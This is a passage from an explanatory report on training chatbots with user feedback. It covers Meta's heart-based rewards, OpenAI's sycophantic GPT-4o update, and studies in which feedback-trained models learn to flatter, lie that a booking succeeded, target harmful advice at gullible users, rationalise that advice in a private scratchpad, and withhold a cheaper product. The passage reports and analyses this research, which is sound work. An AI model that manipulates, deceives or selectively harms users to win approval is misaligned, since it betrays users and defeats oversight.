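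In these studies, the researchers or an AI model decided what the user had felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to detect this dissatisfaction from the user's next message. About 18% of the messages followed a disliked reply, so flagging messages at random would be right about 18% of the time. The best detector scored 33%, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The same type of detector still scored 32% when given only the chatbot's reply, without the user's reaction.

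Some of their examples show why the task is hard. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, disliked the list, and then asked for "5 more". A Japanese user told the chatbot it had the wrong television programme, but had not marked its reply as dissatisfying. Satisfied and dissatisfied users can send very similar messages, so no detector that reads only the message could always tell them apart. The study is small, though, and a larger dataset might produce a better detector.

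Better detection would help with errors that users notice at once, but not with the case of the woman with the angry brother, who followed up on Monday by asking for a harsher last line. A system that classified her message correctly would label the first draft too mild and train the chatbot to write the harsher version straight away.

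## What do chatbots learn when users' immediate approval is the reward?

A heart or a thumbs-up is better evidence that a user liked a reply than another message is, because the user gives it deliberately to show approval. Few people leave one. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Researchers at Meta still used the hearts to train new versions of the chatbot, which they then tested on the public.

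### Training on hearts at Meta

The researchers first built a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Only about 1,000 in a million random replies would have had one, so they assembled a million examples in which 100,000 did. The model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate when Meta tried those versions on users.

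The reward model trained on users' heart reactions was poor at telling true replies from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

The researchers trained three versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. All three gave the same weights to the rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so when the chatbot was trained to earn hearts on ordinary users' prompts, the safety model did not score its replies.

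| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. The version with no weight on hearts received about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the other two received 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain, about 10%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is greater, because that calculation treats every prompt as independent and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The 28% gain is probably too large for this to matter.

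The researchers say the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but their figures show some loss of both. Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose, which suggests that training on hearts caused the drop. Safety violations were about 12% more common in both versions trained on hearts, and tripling the weight made no difference. With only one model at each weight, the increase in violations could be an effect of training on hearts or ordinary variation between training runs.

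The goodbyes are easier to explain, because people often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to close conversations, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions as the other version. One reply contained both a greeting and a goodbye, and the version with the highest weight said "bye" several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. A reward for continued conversation would discourage goodbyes, because they usually end the exchange.

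Goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts, though. If a reply with "bye" attracts twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Apart from the goodbyes, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships carried an unusually high risk of distorting users' judgment. A reviewer can quickly spot a misplaced goodbye but would find it much harder to tell whether a warmer reply about someone's marriage was worse advice.

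The published results of the live test don't help with that question, because they cover only hearts and omit thumbs-down, complaints and return visits for all three versions. The version that gained 280 hearts per million replies could have drawn more thumbs-down or fewer. Meta does collect thumbs-down, and the researchers had used them alongside hearts to study which ratings predict that a user will return.

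The researchers suggest instead counting a predicted heart only if the reply also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when she had just said hello. This should work for failures that the helpfulness model can detect. It would help less with a supportive reply that both models score highly but the user later regrets.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

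OpenAI began training on its customers' preferences before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reproduced in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and the company trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Some employees warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

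*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI chose another update in spring 2025. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

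But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI chose the test results over its staff's unease and released HH.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Over the weekend, the company monitored early use while people complained publicly about the flattery. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

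The previous version, called GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left users with a model that OpenAI considered too flattering.

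### Which part of the update was to blame?

OpenAI said that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and included fresher training data. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it, although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

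The company is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory generally did so.

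Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the comparison 0.06 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.04, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.02, so further training will make flattery more common. OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, so this reversal would show up only in tests of the combined model, and OpenAI's tests of that model did not cover sycophancy.

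Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer diagnosis by teams at OpenAI, who examined HH and found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account includes the most direct test, which would be to train the same update without the thumbs data and compare the two models.

Late feedback can't be the whole explanation either, because the new reward included thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users who disliked a flattering reply as they read it could give it a thumbs-down immediately, and training would count that against the reply. Training still appears to have favoured flattery, so either too few users objected at that moment or their objections counted for too little.

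Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just described her side of a quarrel is a poor judge of whether the reply was too kind to her. A different rater reading the same exchange would have less reason to enjoy the flattery. If Lambert is right, asking the user again a week later would help only if she could see the quarrel more impartially by then.

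Repetition may also have played a part. Fortune quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who guessed that OpenAI had a "New Coke" problem. New Coke was a sweeter recipe that did well in taste tests in the 1980s but provoked a backlash when Coca-Cola replaced the original with it. Similarly, users might prefer a response with a compliment in a single comparison but tire of compliments after many conversations. The report that HH's test users came back more often is some evidence against this, unless the test was too short for them to tire of the compliments.

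A third possibility is that the complaints and the A/B test results came from different people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and the people in the A/B test may have had different tastes. The test could then have looked good and the release gone badly without anyone changing their mind.

These public complaints took only a day or two. Reports of more serious harm took much longer, and one of the first signs of that harm looked like praise. In March 2025, before HH was released to the public, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

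By November, the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in August. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases, some of which began under earlier versions. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI and others consider it unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how many would have happened anyway.

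### What OpenAI changed

Most of the remedies that OpenAI announced in May concern what happens before a release. The company promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- improve its other automated tests and A/B tests
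- give more weight to hands-on testing by its staff
- sometimes let volunteers try a version before release and comment on it
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The first of these would have mattered most in April, because the testers' unease was OpenAI's only warning before the release. It still depends on people trusting a vague impression over a favourable number, despite commercial pressure to do the opposite. Testers who spend a few days with a model also can't see what happens to someone who follows its advice for three months.

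In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The post doesn't describe the new measure, how long the company waits for it or whether it is used as a reward in training. OpenAI says it cares less about how much time people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that the product is useful.

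There is good reason to doubt that return visits can serve as the long-term check. According to the four employees, HH, the version OpenAI withdrew for flattery, had done better than its rivals on return visits. OpenAI's own explanation says that its A/B tests examine "usage patterns", among other things, but gives no figures for HH.

The results of a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are consistent with HH. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Frequent use was therefore a poor indicator of wellbeing, whether it harmed people or people who were already struggling turned to the chatbot more.

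Long-term satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of whether a chatbot is good for its users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users objected that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, were still using it every day when OpenAI announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. They had used GPT-4o for months or years and still approved of it, so they would have rated it well in a satisfaction survey however long the company waited. Some of them may have been right about what was good for them, but a survey can't identify which.

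OpenAI also trained GPT-5 specifically to be less sycophantic. It scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the model's system card (its published safety report). In an October addendum, OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. These measures penalise kinds of reply that the company already believes are harmful, so they can work before anyone reports harm, but they cover only harms that somebody has thought to test for.

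OpenAI continued to pursue user approval, but The Wall Street Journal reports that it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December an internal memo from Altman called for "better use of user signals" to top rankings such as LM Arena. According to the Journal, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

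### Simulated users who are easy to influence

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small language models only on the approval of simulated users. For most experiments they used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of their scenarios.

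Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers collected thousands of conversations, labelled the highest-rated ones thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on those labels. They then repeated the process with the retrained chatbot until its ratings stopped rising.

The chatbot faced four situations:

| Situation | Why harmful replies earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
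|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | The user likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking system fails | The user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Users who try it enjoy it at first and give higher ratings | To leave out the risks |
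| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

The booking case comes closest to a late harm report. A customer who is told that her ticket is confirmed gives a good rating, and would find out only at the airport that this was false. The experiment doesn't capture that discovery, because the conversation lasts two turns and the rating at that point is final. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness as one of four reasons why feedback can reward harmful replies. The others are a preference for agreement, ignorance of what the chatbot has done, and deliberate sabotage.

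Not every user of a therapy chatbot would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers next made most users sensible. Only a small group, whose background details implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still approved of harmful advice. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise its members from the conversation and give harmful advice only to them, while advising everyone else properly. It also learned to do this when the groups differed in ways other than gullibility.

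A chatbot earns the most approval by encouraging the 2% and advising the other 98% well. Encouraging everyone would lose the good ratings of the 98%, and advising everyone well would lose those of the 2%. Users' own messages contain many clues about them. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the chatbot normally knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.

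A company would struggle to find the problem by sampling conversations. Someone who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the 2%. Average ratings would look excellent, since both groups are pleased.

The researchers tried two safeguards in training. The first was to mix in examples from two public safety datasets. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a company could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

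The second safeguard was a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which acted as a judge and removed harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions: two gave the judge different instructions, a third had it grade harm on a five-point scale, and a fourth kept the rejected replies as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was reliably best. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to discourage the user from travelling instead, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was bad at recognising this as harmful. In the therapy and political scenarios, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

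Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the damage. Scores often barely moved after training, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% did, the trained chatbot's scores matched the original's. This matters for OpenAI's remedies because a general sycophancy test could have caught HH, which flattered people indiscriminately, but could miss a model that flattered only those who responded to it. Williams and colleagues recommend also inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of prompts used in training. A company training on user feedback has the training conversations, but outside testers usually don't.

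Reading the chatbot's reasoning would also have been an unreliable check. When the researchers let it think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

The experiments show what this training can do, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and decided in advance which users would reward it. They say the scenario about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The experiments involved no real users, partly because it would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it harms them. The models were also small by 2024 standards and far less capable than those of 2026, which could be better at exploiting a user or at recognising that they should not.

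The training also used approval alone, whereas Meta and OpenAI combined it with other rewards. Meta's version with the highest weight on hearts became effusive and said goodbye too often, which are much milder problems than encouraging drug use. The difference could be due to Meta's other rewards, to its limit on how much training could change the model, or to real users being harder to exploit than simulated ones.

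There is also no evidence that ChatGPT learned to single out vulnerable people. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at about 560,000 people. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally could harm these users far more than others without having learned anything about them. A test on ordinary prompts should detect general flattery, but to detect targeting, the company has to compare the chatbot's answers to the same request from people with different histories.

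Williams and colleagues did not test what happens when users can change their ratings, but their simulation could be extended to do so. The customer with no ticket could withdraw her thumbs-up after the flight, and the researchers could set how long such corrections take and how often customers make them. They could then measure how many corrections it takes to stop the chatbot from lying, and whether it switches to lies that customers take longer to discover.

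## Can the later judgment be predicted or simulated before the reward is given?

A customer who finds out at the airport that she has no ticket will change her rating too late for that night's training. A company that doesn't want to wait can try to predict her later rating from what it already knows, or simulate the trip to the airport and ask for a rating afterwards. Recommender companies have worked mainly on prediction, and some chatbot researchers have tried simulation.

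### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that people use in place of a later outcome they can't yet observe. Doctors testing a drug may measure blood pressure, for example, because heart attacks take years to appear. Online companies often combine several early measures, S, with what they already knew about the user, X, to predict the later outcome, Y:

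surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The company fits this prediction to old data in which Y is known, then applies it to users of a new version. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions that make the result valid. Assignment to the new version must be random, at least among users with the same X. The new version must affect the later outcome only through the early measures, so that once the company knows S and X, knowing which version a user received would not help it predict Y. The relationship between the early measures and the later outcome must also be the same in the old data as in the new.

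The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways it can fail. The new version may affect the outcome in ways that the early measures miss. Or something the company can't see, such as how much free time people have, may raise both the early measure and the later outcome, so that the early measure seems to affect the outcome more than it does. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a change raises early engagement but lowers retention.

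A surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company optimises for it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that notices a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then sends a notification every seven days. Suppose that 60% of people who open an app on day 7 are still using it on day 60, compared with 20% of those who don't. If half of new users open it on day 7, then 40% will still be using it on day 60. With the notification, 70% open it on day 7, and the surrogate predicts that 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% will stay. But the additional people opened the app only because of the notification, and they are no more likely to stay than before. The true figure is still 40%, or lower if the notifications annoy some users into leaving.

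A thumbs-up could likewise become a worse surrogate once training has found ways to earn it other than being useful.

### Predicting satisfaction at Netflix and Spotify

Netflix predicts feedback that hasn't arrived yet. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company scores each recommendation by what the member did with it, such as playing a show, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. Someone may watch a few minutes on the first day and take weeks to finish. Waiting would make the recommender especially bad at recommending new titles, so a separate model estimates the missing feedback from the member's behaviour so far. If finishing a show were worth one point and the model estimated a 30% chance that the member would finish, the recommendation would get 0.3 points now.

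Pan and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions add no information beyond the early behaviour they are based on. But the predictions let Netflix define its reward in terms of things it understands, such as finishing a show, and correct for biases in who gives feedback. They also report that models scoring higher on the predicted reward sometimes leave members' long-term satisfaction unchanged in live tests, or reduce it. They usually attribute this to a reward that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction.

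*GenRec* (2026) describes Netflix's newer ranking model, which is built on a large language model and uses predictions of this kind to weight its training examples. Reward models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with members returning, exploring more of the catalogue and continuing to watch. Netflix then multiplies each example's loss by a weight based on those estimates. In a four-week test on about 10% of its traffic, the new ranker raised the company's main metric by 0.006%, which was statistically significant because the test was so large. The test compared the whole ranker with the old one, so it can't show how much the weights contributed.

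Spotify has stronger evidence that a later target helps. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, report that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Spotify began to score podcasts it recommended to new listeners by

chance of trying the show × expected days of listening over the next 60 days, if tried

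A show that 10% of people try and then play on 3 days scores 0.3 (0.10 × 3), while one that 5% try and then play on 12 days scores 0.6 (0.05 × 12). In one test of the long-term approach, listening from recommendations rose 81% over 60 days among affected users.

The drawback was that Spotify needed 60 days of data on each show, so it gave every new release the same default estimate. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, solved this by learning from older shows how the first days of listening relate to the rest, then updating the estimate for each new show as the days pass. Suppose that listeners play a typical show on 8 of the 60 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days between shows, and that first-week listening has a correlation of 0.7 with the total. A new show with a first week one standard deviation above average would get an estimate of 8 + 0.7 × 4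 = 10.8 days. The remaining uncertainty would be 4 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 2.9 days, and it would shrink each week. (This assumes enough listeners to measure the first week accurately.)

Spotify tested the method on one shelf of its home page for two months. For recent releases, each recommendation shown led to over 50% more days of listening than under the older system, which waited for the full 60 days. Across all shows on the shelf, the gain was 7%, although people tried slightly fewer new shows. Spotify has since rolled the method out to all users.

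In simulations on Spotify's data, Zhang and colleagues also tried a cruder surrogate, whether a listener came back to the show the next day. A program that maximised this measure lost reward throughout the simulation because it never learned which shows people kept listening to. The method that updated its estimates daily did almost as well as a hypothetical program that knew every outcome immediately, but only when it had good data about older shows. Without that data, it did about as badly as waiting 60 days.

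Predicting 60 days of podcast listening is easier than predicting harm, for two reasons. The first week of listening counts toward the 60-day total, so it can't be entirely misleading, whereas a thumbs-up isn't part of any later harm. Spotify also eventually sees the full 60 days for every listener and can learn from them how early and late listening are related. A chatbot company would need follow-up surveys to learn how a thumbs-up relates to later harm.

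In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Google researchers searched the records of a platform with billions of users for early behaviour that predicts more frequent visits five months later. The behaviours they then used as rewards included watching more varied material and returning to the same topics. To find them, they compared people who had started with the same visiting frequency. This removes one obvious source of error, but people who explore more may differ in other ways too.

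### Experiments whose results changed sign

The most reliable way to check a surrogate is to keep an experiment running until the real outcome can be measured. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to compare what their companies had learned. They largely agreed that a change that looks good after a week or two usually still looks good months later, though the size of the effect often changes. Microsoft once searched its experiments for a statistically significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

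*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests with the results on day 63. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure includes tests where neither showed a clear effect, which makes agreement easier. The predictions would have missed at least a fifth of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results.

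A surrogate can also do better than measuring the outcome early. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers chose which *Boston Globe* subscribers should receive discounts. Targeting people by the discounts' effect on revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the newspaper's existing practice. After the first month, an index that predicted 18-month revenue gave estimates close to the eventual result. However, Sigerson and colleagues point out that the test comparing targeting by the index with targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power.

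The exceptions are more relevant to harm reports than the rule. Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals cluster in a few kinds of change, including changes to the quality of what people see. Google's advertising experiments are a well-known case. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about them, explains that extra adverts raise revenue at first, but people gradually learn to ignore them and visit less often. The original paper, also called *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), reports that Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages after the experiments.

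Facebook found something similar when it sent some users only a few notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, but the company continued the experiment for a year because they were more satisfied. According to a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage slowly recovered and ended higher than under the normal notifications.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Google shows more adverts | More revenue | Less revenue |
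| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less use | More use after a year |
| Facebook drops some quality rules, including one against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts viewed after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | 0.5% less viewing after three weeks | More viewing after three months |

Microsoft once deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, which a company could mistake for engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

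In all of these cases, the version that looked better early gave people more of something they later tired of or lost trust in. Flattery raises the same worry, so the general rule that early results hold up is less reassuring for chatbots. How often reversals happen is uncertain. The workshop's participants thought that published examples exaggerate their frequency, because a reversal makes a more interesting story. But reversals could also be missed, because few companies run many long experiments and teams usually stop those with very large effects early.

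These experiments also measured what the companies wanted, such as revenue, visits and viewing time. A change that harmed users without driving them away would pass even a two-year test of this kind.

### Is coming back a benefit?

Meta's researchers chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave them were more likely to return. *Retention* here meant that someone who had started using the chatbot was still active between days 8 and 14. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares this with the share of replies that each person had rated on the first day:

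| 10-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| A heart | +8% |
| A thumbs-up | +5% |
| A thumbs-down | −7% |

The odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. If 40% of people would otherwise come back, an 8% rise in the odds brings that to 41.9%. For someone who received ten replies on the first day, ten percentage points equals one extra heart.

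The researchers adjusted for the number of messages people sent and images they requested, but the link between hearts and returning is still a correlation. Cheerful people, or people who already liked the idea of a chatbot, might both give more hearts and come back more often. Even if hearts did cause people to return, training on them would have a tiny effect. The chatbot version with the most hearts gained only 0.028 percentage points, which at the rate in the table would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

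The larger problem is that return visits are a doubtful sign of benefit, as suggested by the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users. Good help can also make a return unnecessary. Someone who asked a chatbot how to contest a parking fine and won has no reason to come back soon.

Retention is somewhat more informative at Netflix, where members have to keep paying and the product is entertainment. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, it measures whether people want more advice, which doesn't show that the advice was good. Retention is also hard to learn from. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring the effect of one recommendation on months of app use to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health.

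### Rating a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues call their method of training on ratings of simulated outcomes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS). They distinguish two ways to value a conversation. Both average the user's *utility*, meaning how well things turn out for her, over the possible states of the world. The *foresight value* uses the probabilities that the user believes after the chat:

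foresight value = Σ (user's belief that s is true) × (utility if s is true)

The *hindsight value* replaces her beliefs with the probabilities of a simulator that hasn't seen the chat:

hindsight value = Σ (simulator's probability that s is true) × (utility if s is true)

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in the shop has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it says that the cheapest one has 8K and she is 90% sure it does, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on her immediate opinion would therefore reward a lie that training on the simulated outcome would punish.

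In the experiments, the large language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the simulator. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, and the customer had to ask about them. After chatting, the customer chose one of three products or none, and the simulator revealed whether the purchase met her requirement. She then compared the service with a second shop's. The researchers trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 of these comparisons. They trained other copies on judgments that the simulated customer gave before learning the outcome.

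The researchers scored utility as −1 if the customer bought a product that failed her requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. With one standard training method, the version of Llama-2-7B trained on immediate judgments had a nearly perfect satisfaction rating (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1) but a utility of −0.71. The version trained with hindsight had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18. They found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

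Training on shopping also affected other behaviour. On a set of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate judgments and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each had one shopping task with a requirement such as 8K resolution. Participants chose what to ask, read replies the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. They then rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

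| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of about 100 people, while the later ratings differ by more than one point. A company that tested the two chatbots only on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

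The study is good evidence that hindsight training can produce a chatbot that real people are happier with once they know the facts. But participants gave their later rating within a five-minute session, didn't spend their own money, and had been told what they needed. In ordinary life, people discover some of their requirements only after the purchase, and they disagree about which ones mattered.

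The simulated customer was a reasonable substitute for real ones in this setting. In a separate study, its actions matched people's 95% of the time, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. The agreement on shops is encouraging, but a simulator with a true agreement rate of only 74% would still match the majority in all ten scenarios 5% of the time.

### Can errors in the simulator reward deception?

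Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be perfect. If it never sees the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can change the simulator's estimates about a television, including any errors in them. The chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort those estimates.

Their results give this some support. When they replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, which simulated outcomes less accurately, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate judgments. But checking a television against one listed requirement leaves little room for serious errors.

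The argument also covers only one kind of incentive. The chatbot can't change the simulator's estimates, but it can still change what the customer buys, and so which of the simulator's errors affect the reward. Suppose a shop sells two mattresses, and 30% of customers would be happy with the first and 70% with the second. The simulator estimates the second figure correctly but puts the first at 90%. If a happy customer is worth 1 and an unhappy one −1, the simulator values the mattresses at 0.8 and 0.4, while their true values are −0.4 and 0.4. Training will reward the chatbot for selling the first mattress, and for any false claim that helps to sell it, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't expose the claim.

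Liang and colleagues report a failure close to this. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight told her that the $950 one was her only option. She bought it, and in the simulation she then learned that it had adjustable racks but learned nothing about the cheaper one, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information and acknowledge that their method could still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices.

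A simulation can also stop too early. The researchers prove that the error from ignoring everything after N steps shrinks as N grows. If each step is a day, the error is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference between two outcomes, where γ is the weight given to each day's outcomes relative to the previous day's. With γ = 0.99, a one-week simulation could miss up to 92% of that difference, and a one-year simulation up to about 2.5%. This assumes the simulator is accurate for the whole year.

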